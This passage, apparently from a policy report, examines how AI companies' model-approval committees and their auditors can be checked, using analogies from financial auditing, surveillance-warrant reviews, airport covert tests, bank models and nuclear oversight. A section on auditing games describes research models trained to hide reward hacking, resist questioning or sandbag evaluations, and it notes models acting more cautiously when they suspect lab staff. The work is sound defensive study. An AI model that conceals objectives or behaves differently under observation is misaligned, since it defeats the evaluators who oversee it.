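Anthropic's own arrangements show how hard its conditions are to meet. It chose Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

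Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, the two announced a partnership to bring Claude to Accenture's clients and train about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture may want to keep Anthropic happy as a partner, even though it is large enough to easily survive losing the evaluation fees. On the checklist, Accenture does worse than METR on payment and outside interests, and no better on selection. Anthropic was right to admit the problem publicly, and it could now pay the same money into a fund that someone else controls.

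METR avoids this conflict by relying on donors. In August 2026, METR announced on its *Updates* page that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Few evaluators could do the same, and Tech Policy Press considers philanthropy too unpredictable to support the whole field.

According to NDTV, METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. These terms would help with scope and publication, but the company would still choose the evaluator and could still end its access. The Indian Express reports that companies and evaluators were also discussing having company employees observe the evaluators at work, which would conflict with METR's proposal because an approver couldn't speak privately with an observer in the room.

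Control over publication has been the most disputed point. In September, Anthropic's chief executive said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later. But two people familiar with the talks said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that its past evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. The sources were anonymous, but Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anyone using the checklist should therefore ask to see the contract and give little weight to a chief executive's speech.

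A common standard would make it easier for evaluators to refuse bad terms, because each would worry less that a competitor might accept them. The AI Evaluator Forum has written one, AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. METR staff contributed to it. The White House Accord doesn't define independence or require companies to use AEF-1.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), she warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods and accept independent review of their work, with accreditation where appropriate. Her company would gain if accreditation became a requirement, so that proposal needs support from someone with less commercial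 interest in it. Disclosure and outside review would apply to Schellman as much as to its competitors.

None of these proposals does much to stop a company from dropping a watcher after one bad report. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) recommends irrevocable funding and fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause. Yoshino and Lemos both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta launched to review its decisions on social media posts, so they are recommending their own model. Still, they make specific criticisms of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees serve terms of only one year and its governing agreement isn't public, although directors appointed by the Trust now hold a majority on Anthropic's board. A company could give the auditor of its gate a three-year contract, long enough to cover about ten major releases, with the fee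 paid in advance to a third party.

Contracts can't stop auditors from befriending the staff they audit, however. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, enjoy Friday drinks with the staff and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Resident bank examiners face the same risk. An evaluation organisation can reduce it by sending different people every year or so, while staying on as the evaluator and keeping its knowledge of the company.

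### Who checks the auditors

Financial auditing in the United States has the same basic conflict of interest, because listed companies choose and pay their auditors. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, a nonprofit corporation that registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. Listed companies and brokers fund it through fees, so no audit firm can punish it by withholding money.

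Each year, PCAOB inspectors review a selection of finished audits. In their 2024 inspections, they found serious deficiencies in 39% of them, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest US firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%.

A deficiency of this kind means the auditors signed their opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the company's accounts may still have been correct. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rates don't apply to audits in general, and a change in how they choose could explain part of the improvement.

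Even so, more than twenty years after inspections began, the largest firms had too little evidence in a fifth of the audits that inspectors reopened. AI auditors are newer, have less settled methods and face no comparable inspection, so a report that an approval gate works could rest on just as little evidence without anyone finding out.

Inspecting AI auditors needn't take a large agency. At the release rate estimated earlier, the six signatories of the White House Accord would need about 20 release audits a year, and inspectors could reopen four or five of them. The inspectors would choose which audits to reopen, read the auditor's working papers and check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. California's new process for validating AI auditors could be a starting point.

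Inspectors need to pass the checklist too. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges, partly because its staff had used stolen information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG had hired people from the PCAOB, and an employee still there leaked confidential plans while hoping for a job at the firm. A waiting period before inspectors can join a firm they have inspected would make such leaks less tempting.

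### Watchers that miss the same failures

A company can try to compensate for one imperfect watcher by adding another. Suppose each of two watchers catches half of all gate failures. If whether one misses a failure has no bearing on whether the other does, the share they catch together is:

1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 75%

If two watchers each catch half of all failures and their misses are independent, together they catch 75%. If they miss the same failures, they still catch only 50%. With five such watchers, the figures would be 97% and 50%. The public therefore learns very little from a company's list of five oversight layers unless the company also explains how the layers differ.

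The more realistic case lies in between. Suppose 40% of gate failures are empty approvals that leave no trace in the paperwork. An auditor who reads only documents finds five-sixths of the other failures, which is 50% of the total. A second document reader, working separately, raises the share to:

0.6 × (1 − 1/6 × 1/6) ≈ 58%

Document readers can never catch more than 60% of failures, however many the company hires. Suppose the second watcher instead only interviews staff, and finds half of the failures that the paperwork hides but none of the others. Alone, this interviewer would catch only 20% of failures, far fewer than a document reader. Together, the interviewer and the first auditor would catch 70%.

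Watchers can also share less obvious weaknesses. An internal auditor and an outside one may use the same AI model to summarise the deliberation record, so both miss whatever it leaves out. Krywko reports another example from tests that Transluce published in August 2026. Leading models tended to answer more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning, when they inferred that the user was an employee of an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but company testers and outside testers could both be seeing more cautious behaviour than ordinary users see, and the approvers would treat their matching results as confirmation.

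Before adding a watcher, a company should ask which failures the existing ones would miss and whether the new one could catch them. Internal auditors and METR differ in what they see and whom they can tell, but executives can pressure both, the auditors through their careers and METR through its access. A government examiner with the legal right to demand the record wouldn't share that weakness, even if the examiner knew less about the models.

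## Measuring the quality of approvals

The approval rate, the share of submitted models that the approvers pass, is the easiest measure to get, but it is very weak evidence of how well they judge models. If a company tests its models early and fixes or drops the bad ones before submission, a careful committee may approve everything for years, just as a careless one would. A low rate is no better as evidence, because engineers may be submitting unfinished work and leaving the committee to find the faults.

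Suppose that 95% of submissions deserve approval. A perfect gate would then approve ten in a row with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, while a gate that stops nothing would always do so. A watcher who at first considers the two gates equally likely should, after ten approvals, put the chance of the useless one at:

1 / (1 + 0.60) ≈ 63%

Ten approvals have raised the estimate only from 50% to 63%. The watcher wants to know how often the approvers would stop a model they should stop. Signs in the deliberation record give weak evidence of this, re-reviews of past files give better evidence, and planted test cases give the best.

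### Signs in the record

Each of these signs can have an innocent cause, and a company that knows what the watcher counts can hide most of them.

| Sign | Innocent cause | How people could hide it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No refusals and few conditions | Engineers fix or drop weak models before submitting them | Managers submit a hopeless model for the committee to refuse; approvers add conditions that cost nothing |
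| Objections without an answer | Someone answered in a call and forgot to write it down | Staff reply to every objection without addressing it |
| Evidence that arrives after the decision | The approvers asked for a repeat test as a condition | Staff file a placeholder on time and replace it later |
| Little reading time per page | The reader is a specialist who saw earlier drafts | Readers leave the file open on their screens |
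| Bypasses | An emergency fix made a filter stricter | Engineers record new models as minor updates |
| Many exceptions | An old rule no longer fits the technology | Managers loosen the rule so that nobody needs an exception |
| Criteria changed close to a decision | New research showed that a test measured the wrong thing | Managers change the criteria months earlier, once they can guess the model's results |

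Conditions are worth counting only if they changed something, for example by delaying the release, removing a feature or leading to another test.

Reading time is most useful as a measure of approval quality when it is too short for reviewers to have read the material properly. The committee with five hours to read its 300-page safety case had one minute per page, which is too little for people who don't know the subject.

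Changes to the criteria are harder to interpret. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments in their safety frameworks or made them less specific. Without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a convenient one. Most of the frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. Approvers never need an exception under such wording, so a watcher who counts exceptions will find none.

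The signs are more informative when the watcher considers them together and compares them over time. If reading time halves, objections stop, and exceptions increase soon after the company announces a launch date, a single innocent cause is unlikely to explain all three changes.

Internal auditors are best placed to collect these figures because they can take them from the company's systems after every approval. An outside auditor should recalculate a few from the raw logs. Even accurate figures can't show whether an approval was right, so someone also has to reread the file.

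### The audits of surveillance applications

Re-review is unusually well documented in US surveillance law. To wiretap or search someone in a foreign-intelligence investigation, the FBI must show a special court probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The judges hear only the government's side and, like the approvers of a model, depend on a file written by people who want the request approved.

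Since 2001, FBI agents have had to keep a file, called a Woods File, of documents supporting every factual statement in an application. A supervisor then signs a form confirming that the file supports every statement.

In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported serious errors in four applications from one investigation and set out to learn whether other applications had similar errors. His staff chose 29 of the more than 700 applications that eight FBI field offices had submitted over five years. The court had approved all 29. In *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, Horowitz (2020) reported that the FBI couldn't find the original files for four of them, and for three of those didn't know whether a file had ever existed. The other 25 all contained statements that the file contradicted or didn't clearly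 support. They averaged about 20 such statements each, and the worst had about 65.

FBI lawyers then rechecked the 29 applications, and the Justice Department reported the errors to the court. The final report by the department's inspector general, *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), gives the totals.

| Result | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Errors that the department reported to the court | 209, in 27 of the 29 applications |
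| Errors that the department considered material | 4 |
| Further statements without support in the file, which the FBI later found elsewhere | 209 |
| Missing or incomplete files among more than 7,000 applications from 2015 to 2020 | At least 183 |

Many of the errors were small, such as a wrong date. One of the four material errors was more troubling because the application reported that the target had expressed support for an organisation but left out evidence that the target had said this to provoke law enforcement officers.

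The department concluded that none of the errors undermined the court's findings of probable cause, so all 29 approvals may have been right. But the department was judging its own applications, and the inspector general took no position on the question. The sample wasn't random, so its error rate doesn't necessarily hold for all applications, although the problems appeared in all eight offices.

The audit is much stronger evidence about the supervisors. They were supposed to check every statement, but DOJ OIG found that the files generally contained no evidence of how thoroughly they had done so. The errors were the kind this check was meant to catch. Many supervisors appear to have signed without a meaningful review, even if the court reached the right decisions.

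The FBI and the Justice Department had also been re-reviewing applications. Horowitz examined 34 of their reports, covering 42 applications from the same offices, and counted about 390 problems. Only three applications had none. But the field offices knew in advance which applications the reviewers would read and had time to gather missing documents. FBI headquarters logged its own lawyers' reports only to confirm that the reviews had taken place, and nobody there analysed the combined results.

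An AI company could easily make the same mistakes. Its reviewers should choose files without advance notice, read the copy that staff saved when the vote was held, and send the combined results to the directors.

### Reviewing a safety case again

Checking facts against a file is easier than judging a safety argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review in which six people each spent about a day a week for three months on a public safety case from Google DeepMind. The safety case argues that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro isn't capable of causing severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

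Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then looked for ways the conclusion could be wrong. DeepMind's argument depends on the premise that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. The reviewers cited two accidents in response, both involving ordinary mistakes that got past ordinary controls. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The reviewers had defined severe harm as at least $1 billion in losses, so only the CrowdStrike crash qualifies, but one counterexample is enough to cast doubt on the premise.

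The reviewers also couldn't tell who would use the model. "Internal deployment" might have meant one research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. An approver would need to know this before judging the risk.

The work took about four person-months. Reviewing ten files at this depth would take 40, so a routine re-review has to be limited to judging whether a competent reviewer new to the case would have approved the model, given the same file and criteria.

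### Ten approvals and two reviewers

Suppose an outside auditor wants to re-review ten of last year's approvals at the company that built M.

1. A clerk working for the auditor copies each record as it stood just before the vote, and removes the launch date and anything written later.
2. The clerk adds two submissions that the committee never approved, such as drafts that engineers withdrew. Without them, the reviewers would know that every file ended in a yes.
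3. Two reviewers who took no part in the decisions read the files separately. They apply the criteria in force at the time and write down whether they would have approved the model, and why.
4. Each reviewer notes any model they recognised and what they know about its later history.
5. The clerk reveals the decisions, and the reviewers compare their answers.

The reviewers must not know the outcome because people who know that a model caused no trouble tend to find its approval reasonable. Hiding the outcome is difficult when the model is famous, so at least one reviewer should come from outside the industry's small group of evaluators.

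In an invented result, both reviewers would have approved seven of the ten models and refused one. They disagree about the other two, with each approving one that the other refused. They have therefore agreed on 80% of the files, which sounds good. But each said yes to eight files out of ten, and two people who did that at random would agree this often:

(0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 68%

The reviewers agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance, which suggests that the criteria leave too much to individual judgment, although ten files are too few to be sure. A third reviewer should read the two disputed files.

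When both reviewers refuse a file, it goes back to the approvers, who may have known something reassuring that the file leaves out. If so, the record is incomplete. Otherwise, they probably approved a model that failed their own criteria.

Independent auditors can do this better than internal auditors, who will remember how most of the launches went. Government examiners with the right to demand records could do it without the company's consent. But no reviewer can find a fact that staff left out of the file, or reproduce the pressure that approvers felt a week before a launch.

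### Covert tests at airports

Of these methods, only planted test cases show directly whether approvers stop what they should. US airports have used this method for years, with undercover testers trying to carry fake bombs and weapons past Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners.

In 2015, US airport screeners failed 67 of 70 undercover tests, according to officials interviewed about a classified report for *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). One tester set off an alarm, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

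Roth (2015), the inspector general responsible for the 2015 tests, told Congress in *TSA: Security Gaps* that his testers were auditors without special knowledge or training, and that the results were consistent at all eight airports. The TSA's head had argued in 2013 that the agency's covert testers were like "super terrorists" because they knew exactly how screening worked, but that defence doesn't fit the 2015 tests.

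Two years later, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cited a source who said a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark". The results are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the apparent improvement came from better screening or easier tests. DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) reported further weaknesses, again without public figures.

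The people being tested also learn to recognise the tests. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared checkpoint tests run by local airport staff with the same tests run by teams from TSA headquarters. Local teams consistently recorded higher detection rates. One screener said colleagues often knew a test was under way because local officials kept using the same bag. At another airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests.

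A separate TSA inspection office was more careful. It notified the airport's security director just before testing began, tested several checkpoints at the same time, and left after the first round, before word could spread.

Finding a weakness doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. The inspection office had referred nine vulnerabilities to a new TSA process for fixing them, but by September 2018 the agency had formally resolved none. Secrecy later made this problem worse. After covert tests in 2025, the Department of Homeland Security restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. By March 2026, nearly five months after the final report, the inspector general still had no formal response. The people who run a gate need the results of a test promptly, even though they must not know about it beforehand.

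### Models with hidden flaws

AI researchers have planted faults in models to test whether auditors can detect them. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four human teams investigated the model, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

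An approval committee that sees only a model's answers may miss a hidden objective, however carefully its members read them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model and trained it to resist questioning. It then almost never revealed its objective, even under unusual prompts that had sometimes worked on the original. The researchers also found an internal feature that was active while the model exploited the flaws, but they didn't test whether it would have led auditors to the objective.

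The UK AI Security Institute made the task harder by including harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two that hid their abilities during tests and three that were harmless but had odd habits. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart, and a referee enforced the rules. The second team classified only one model correctly and wrongly labelled all three harmless models as hiding their abilities. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

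One team and a handful of models can't establish a general error rate, but the exercise shows why a test of approvers needs sound submissions as well as bad ones. Otherwise, a committee that refused everything unusual would get a perfect score.

*AuditBench* is a much larger successor, with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate each model repeatedly and then make ten guesses. The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best additional tool. With that tool, it succeeded in up to 87% of runs on models whose makers had planted the behaviour in a way that made it easier to find, but the tool helped little on the hardest models. A committee's score on planted cases will also depend on how hard the cases are, so a watcher who reports the score should also report how obvious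 each flaw was.

The agent also sometimes failed even when a tool had produced the right evidence, because it didn't use the tool enough, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion. Approvers can make the same mistakes even with a complete file.

### Putting a bad safety case before approvers

A planted safety case must clearly break the company's written criteria, or the approvers can fairly reply that they used their judgment. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) provide a useful template in *Tampered ML*. They took sound experiment plans from published papers and automatically inserted a single flaw into each, usually changing about 2% of the text. A check by human experts suggested that only 86% of the resulting pairs of original and altered plans were valid, so two specialists should separately confirm that a planted safety case deserves refusal before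 anyone uses it.

At M's company, the watcher could take the real safety case for an old update and alter a page in the appendix. The summary would still report that hired testers needed 12 hours to extract weapon instructions, which satisfies the ten-hour rule. But the altered page would show that they tested a version with a stricter filter than the one awaiting approval, so the committee would have no valid test of the model it was about to approve. The file would contain no weapon instructions.

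Approvers usually hear about a major model months before the vote, so they would recognize an invented one as fake. A test is easier to hide among the 36 smaller updates that pass through the gate each year. For a major release, the watcher could alter one part of the real file, but would have to correct it and have the committee vote again before anyone acted on the decision.

Approval of a planted submission must not be able to release anything. The submission carries a digital fingerprint that matches no usable model, and the deployment system blocks it. Right after the vote, before anyone acts on it, the watcher tells the approvers that the submission was planted.

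Only a few people should know about the test beforehand: the watcher, the two specialists, the engineer who controls the block, the employee who submits the file and one independent director who authorises the test. The approvers and their managers must not know. At OpenAI, the director should not come from the Safety and Security Committee, because its members also take part in approvals.

The watcher should also send a sealed description of the test to an outside auditor in advance. The company then can't quietly drop an embarrassing result, or pass off a bad approval of a real model as a test.

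Refusing a flawed file isn't enough for a committee to pass, because it may have returned the file for an unrelated reason, such as a missing signature. Ebadian and colleagues checked whether models that chose the sound plan had noticed the planted flaw, and whoever monitors the gate should check the committee's reasons in the same way.

Approvers will still learn to spot the tests. They will notice an update that nobody had mentioned or an engineer they have never met, and they will compare notes afterwards. The watcher can measure this by asking them, after every vote on a real or planted file, how likely they thought it was to be a test. If their estimates are clearly higher for planted files, their success on those files is poor evidence of how well they review real ones. Varying who writes the planted files and the type of flaw will help for a while. Some suspicion is useful, because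 an approver who thinks any file might be a test has a reason to read all of them.

An outside auditor should design the tests, and internal auditors, who know what submissions normally look like, should add them to the queue. The airport results are a good reason not to leave the whole job to people who work beside the approvers. Safety institutes could help write realistic flaws. Even a well-run test on a minor update can't show that the committee would refuse a flagship model after the company had announced its launch, so private interviews are still necessary.

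### When approvers rely on AI-written assessments

If approvers vote on an assessment written by a model, whoever monitors the gate has to test the model as well as the approvers. Some signs of careful review in the record also become less useful. Reading time is weak evidence of care when everyone reads a two-page summary, and so are thoughtful objections and polite replies when a model can write them for every file.

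In the tests by Ebadian and colleagues, models compared each sound plan with a flawed one in both orders. The best models chose the sound plan both times for about 78% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers had removed pairs that several models found easy, so the models would do better on an ordinary mixture. However, the models saw both plans side by side, whereas an approver sees only one.

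The models sometimes chose a flawed plan because it was more specific, disclosed more or followed common practice. This is a particular concern for safety cases, because a polished but wrong one has all of these qualities. The order of the two plans also affected the models' answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time when the researchers scored each order separately, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. A company can run the same assessment twice with the evidence rearranged, and have a person examine any file on which the answers differ.

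People may not catch the errors a model misses. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers cited an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgment lets their errors through. Judging a safety case is one of those tasks, so in a re-review at least one reviewer should read the original evidence without any AI summary.

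One advantage of AI assessors is that the watcher can test them with hundreds of planted safety cases in a week, which would exhaust a committee's patience. The committee needs a different test, in which the AI-written assessment omits a serious flaw in the evidence. The watcher can then see whether any approver opens the evidence before voting.

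## Setting explicit failure thresholds

Suppose a watcher plants ten unacceptable submissions in a year and the approvers stop seven. The company can call this a good score because the flaws were hard to spot, while a critic can answer that three bad models would have gone through. Unless someone set a passing score beforehand, neither can prove the other wrong, and the company will probably go on using the gate.

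Setting a failure threshold in advance prevents a later argument about whether the gate has failed. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide what to measure, over what period, how many cases to examine, and what result counts as failure.

AI companies already set thresholds for their models, such as OpenAI's High and Critical, but seldom for their own controls. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends pairing each threshold for a dangerous capability with a measurable target for the safeguards. Stelling and colleagues gave one company's safety framework a score of only 6% on such targets. The company promised "rigorous security protocols" without defining "rigorous". It also rated each risk out of 64 before and after safeguards, but set no limit on the score after safeguards. Approvers also need a measurable target.

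### Single events and rates

A single serious event, such as a bypass, a missing deliberation record, or an approval that breaks a written criterion, is usually enough to declare a gate failed, because a working gate makes these events very unlikely. If the deployment system is supposed to block every unapproved version, finding one in use means the block is missing or someone got around it, and a more dangerous model could be deployed the same way. Without a deliberation record, nobody can show that the approvers decided anything.

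These thresholds need exact wording. They should specify whether a bypass includes a version that engineers kept training after the safety tests, and whether a record without the votes counts as missing. An emergency exception isn't a breach if the rules allow it and the approvers recorded it before the model moved past the gate.

Other results need a threshold set as a count or a rate, because good approvers sometimes produce them. A careful committee will occasionally miss a planted flaw, and competent reviewers will sometimes disagree with a reasonable approval, so a single case is weak evidence that the gate has failed.

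Harm caused by a released model should lead to an investigation but belongs in neither group, since it can follow a sound decision.

### Exceptions in 250 trading days

Many banks use their own models to estimate how much they could lose on trading, and the estimates help determine how much capital they must hold. A model that underestimates losses saves the bank money, so supervisors need a way to detect such models.

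Every trading day, the model gives a figure that losses should exceed only 1% of the time. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. An accurate model should have about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, roughly a year. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, an international standard that national authorities write into their own rules, supervisors sort models into three zones. The standard still had these zones in August 2026.

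| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Capital multiplier | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | Normally none |
| 5 to 9 | Amber | 1.70 to 1.92, rising with each exception | More capital |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | Automatic increase; supervisor may forbid the model |

The bank must explain every exception in writing. If it can't produce the figures for a day, that day also counts as an exception. The same rule would suit an approval gate, because a company would gain nothing by withholding an unfavorable file from a re-review.

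The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that there are three zones instead of a single pass mark because an accurate model can fail in a bad year and an inaccurate one can pass by luck. A table gives the chance of each error for every possible cut-off. In it, losses exceed a "slightly wrong" model's figure 2% of the time instead of 1%, and a "clearly wrong" model's figure 3% of the time.

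| Reject the model at | Accurate model rejected | Slightly wrong model accepted | Clearly wrong model accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 or more exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 or more | Under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

No cut-off keeps both kinds of error low. The Committee therefore started the amber zone at the lowest number of exceptions that an accurate model would stay at or below at least 95% of the time, and the red zone at the lowest number it would stay at or below at least 99.99% of the time. A red result is almost certain proof of a bad model, while an amber one costs the bank some money and gives reason to question the model.

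Supervisors can use this method because a bank produces 250 results a year. An approval gate might produce four.

### Colour-coded findings at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to judge nuclear plants on far fewer serious events, so it grades each one by its safety significance. Inspectors' findings are Green (very low significance), White (low), Yellow (moderate) or Red (high). Plant operators also report performance figures, which get the same colours. A table called the Action Matrix links the colours to predetermined responses. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (May 2026) contains the current version.

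| Column | What puts a plant there | Main response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Everything Green, or White findings that the operator identified itself | Routine inspection |
| 2 | Other White results | Extra inspection |
| 3 | One Yellow | Deeper inspection; the NRC's regional head or a deputy meets senior managers |
| 4 | Several Yellows or one Red | Broad inspection, outside assessment of safety culture, meeting with the commissioners |
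| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can protect the public | Order to shut down |

In March, the NRC (2026) reported that 90 of the country's 95 operating reactors were in the top category and the other five were in the second.

A plant can't leave a column just by having a better quarter. A finding counts until an extra inspection shows that the operator has dealt with it, even while the operator appeals against its colour. For an approval gate, this would mean that approvers who have already crossed a failure threshold can't undo that just by blocking the next planted test case.

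The NRC loosened parts of the system in January 2026, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026). The commissioners dropped a rule under which three White findings in the same broad area of performance could move a plant into Column 3. They also stopped counting White findings that operators identify themselves, which should encourage operators to look for their own faults. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, Crowell accepted the second change but voted against dropping the three-finding rule. He noted that no plant had reached Column 3 through White findings since 2015, which he thought could mean that the rule was working.

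The commissioners then approved changes in March that, with earlier ones, cut routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies this by citing clear evidence that plants have performed better since the system began in 2000. Inspectors will also record fewer minor problems under new screening criteria, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

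Cuts to inspection and reporting can loosen a threshold without anyone changing its number. The NRC flags a pattern at a plant when inspectors record at least 20 findings related to human performance in 12 months. If inspectors spend fewer hours looking and record fewer of the problems they see, a plant can stay below 20 without improving. A threshold for an approval gate should therefore specify the amount of checking as well as the result. For example, a gate could be declared failed if it stops six or fewer out of ten tests, rather than if it misses four tests.

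### One material weakness

US financial reporting has a single failure threshold, the material weakness. Companies must have controls that prevent or catch significant errors in their accounts. A material weakness is a fault, or a combination of faults, in those controls that leaves a reasonable possibility of a significant error getting through. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission rule reproduced by FindLaw, managers who find even one material weakness must disclose it and may not call their controls effective.

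Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, auditors can find a material weakness in a company's controls even if the accounts contain no error, as long as the controls could have let one through. Likewise, an approval gate can be declared failed before it lets through a model it should have stopped. Several small faults can also add up to a material weakness if they affect the same part of the accounts. If the company restricts the auditor's work, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

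The consequence of meeting the threshold is clear, but deciding whether a company has met it takes judgment. Managers and auditors can disagree about what is "reasonably possible", whereas a bank's exceptions only need to be counted. The standard also applies to a single date, usually the end of the financial year, so a company could repair a weakness in November and report effective controls in December. A gate that failed in March may have let through three models by then, so its thresholds should cover the whole year.

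The rule still applies, but fewer companies may soon need an auditor to check their controls. In May 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed exempting about 81% of reporting companies from that check. These companies make up about 6.5% of the market by value of publicly traded shares, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*. Managers would still have to assess their own controls (Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Transformative Capital Markets Reforms* describes both the exemption and this requirement). The proposal, which the commission hasn't adopted, would generally exempt newly listed companies of any size for their first five years, including Anthropic until late 2031.

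### What a clean year can show

Suppose an auditor re-reviews 12 approvals, never makes a mistake, and finds that all 12 were right. The gate could still be approving more than a fifth of its models wrongly. If its true failure rate is r, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 12 approvals, this comes to about 22%.

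| Approvals re-reviewed, all sound | True failure rate could be as high as |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |

It takes 59 clean cases to bring the upper bound on the rate of wrong approvals below 5%, and a company with four major decisions a year would need almost 15 years to collect them. Counting smaller updates would shorten the wait. The company that built M approves about 40 submissions a year, including updates, so it could reach 59 in 18 months. But a committee that is careful with updates may still approve a flagship launch it should reject. Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they notice only half of the wrong approvals, 12 clean files are consistent with a true rate of 44%.

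Even an error rate below 5% wouldn't show that the gate works, because if 95% of submissions deserve approval, a gate that approves everything is wrong only 5% of the time. A threshold for how often approvers stop bad models therefore has to be based mainly on planted tests.

### Choosing the line for planted tests

To set the failure threshold, the watcher needs to decide how well a sound gate and a failed one would perform. Suppose a sound gate stops 90% of planted submissions, a failed one stops 50%, and one test's result doesn't affect the next.

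With ten tests, the watcher could declare failure if the approvers stop seven or fewer. A sound gate would get such a low score by missing at least three. The chance of this false alarm is one minus the chances of missing none, one or two:

1 − 0.349 − 0.387 − 0.194 ≈ 7.0%

A failed gate would escape by stopping eight, nine or ten. Since it stops each submission with a probability of one half, all 1,024 possible sequences of results are equally likely, and 56 of them contain at least eight successes:

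(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 5.5%

Four tests are too few to reliably tell a working gate from a failed one. If the watcher declares failure when the approvers stop two or fewer of the four, the false-alarm rate is 5.2%, but 31% of failed gates pass. A watcher who can run only four tests a year shouldn't describe a good score as evidence that the gate works.

Other cut-offs for ten tests trade one error for the other.

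| Declare failure if approvers stop | False alarms | Missed failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 or fewer | 26.4% | 1.1% |
| 7 or fewer | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| 6 or fewer | 1.3% | 17.2% |
| 5 or fewer | 0.2% | 37.7% |

The banking method gives a similar result. With its 95% and 99.99% boundaries, the amber zone would start at three missed tests and the red zone at six.

These error rates depend heavily on the assumed 90% and 50%, which nobody has measured for AI approval committees. If the flaws are harder to spot than intended and a sound gate stops only 80%, the false-alarm rate for "seven or fewer" rises from 7% to 32%. If a failed gate is only moderately bad and stops 70%, it passes 38% of the time. The watcher should therefore test the flaws beforehand on specialists who don't know the purpose of the test, and keep the difficulty about the same from year to year.

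The misses may also share a cause. If all ten submissions contain a cybersecurity flaw and no approver knows that field, the committee may fail every test for the same reason. That result is useful, but it reveals only one weakness in the committee.
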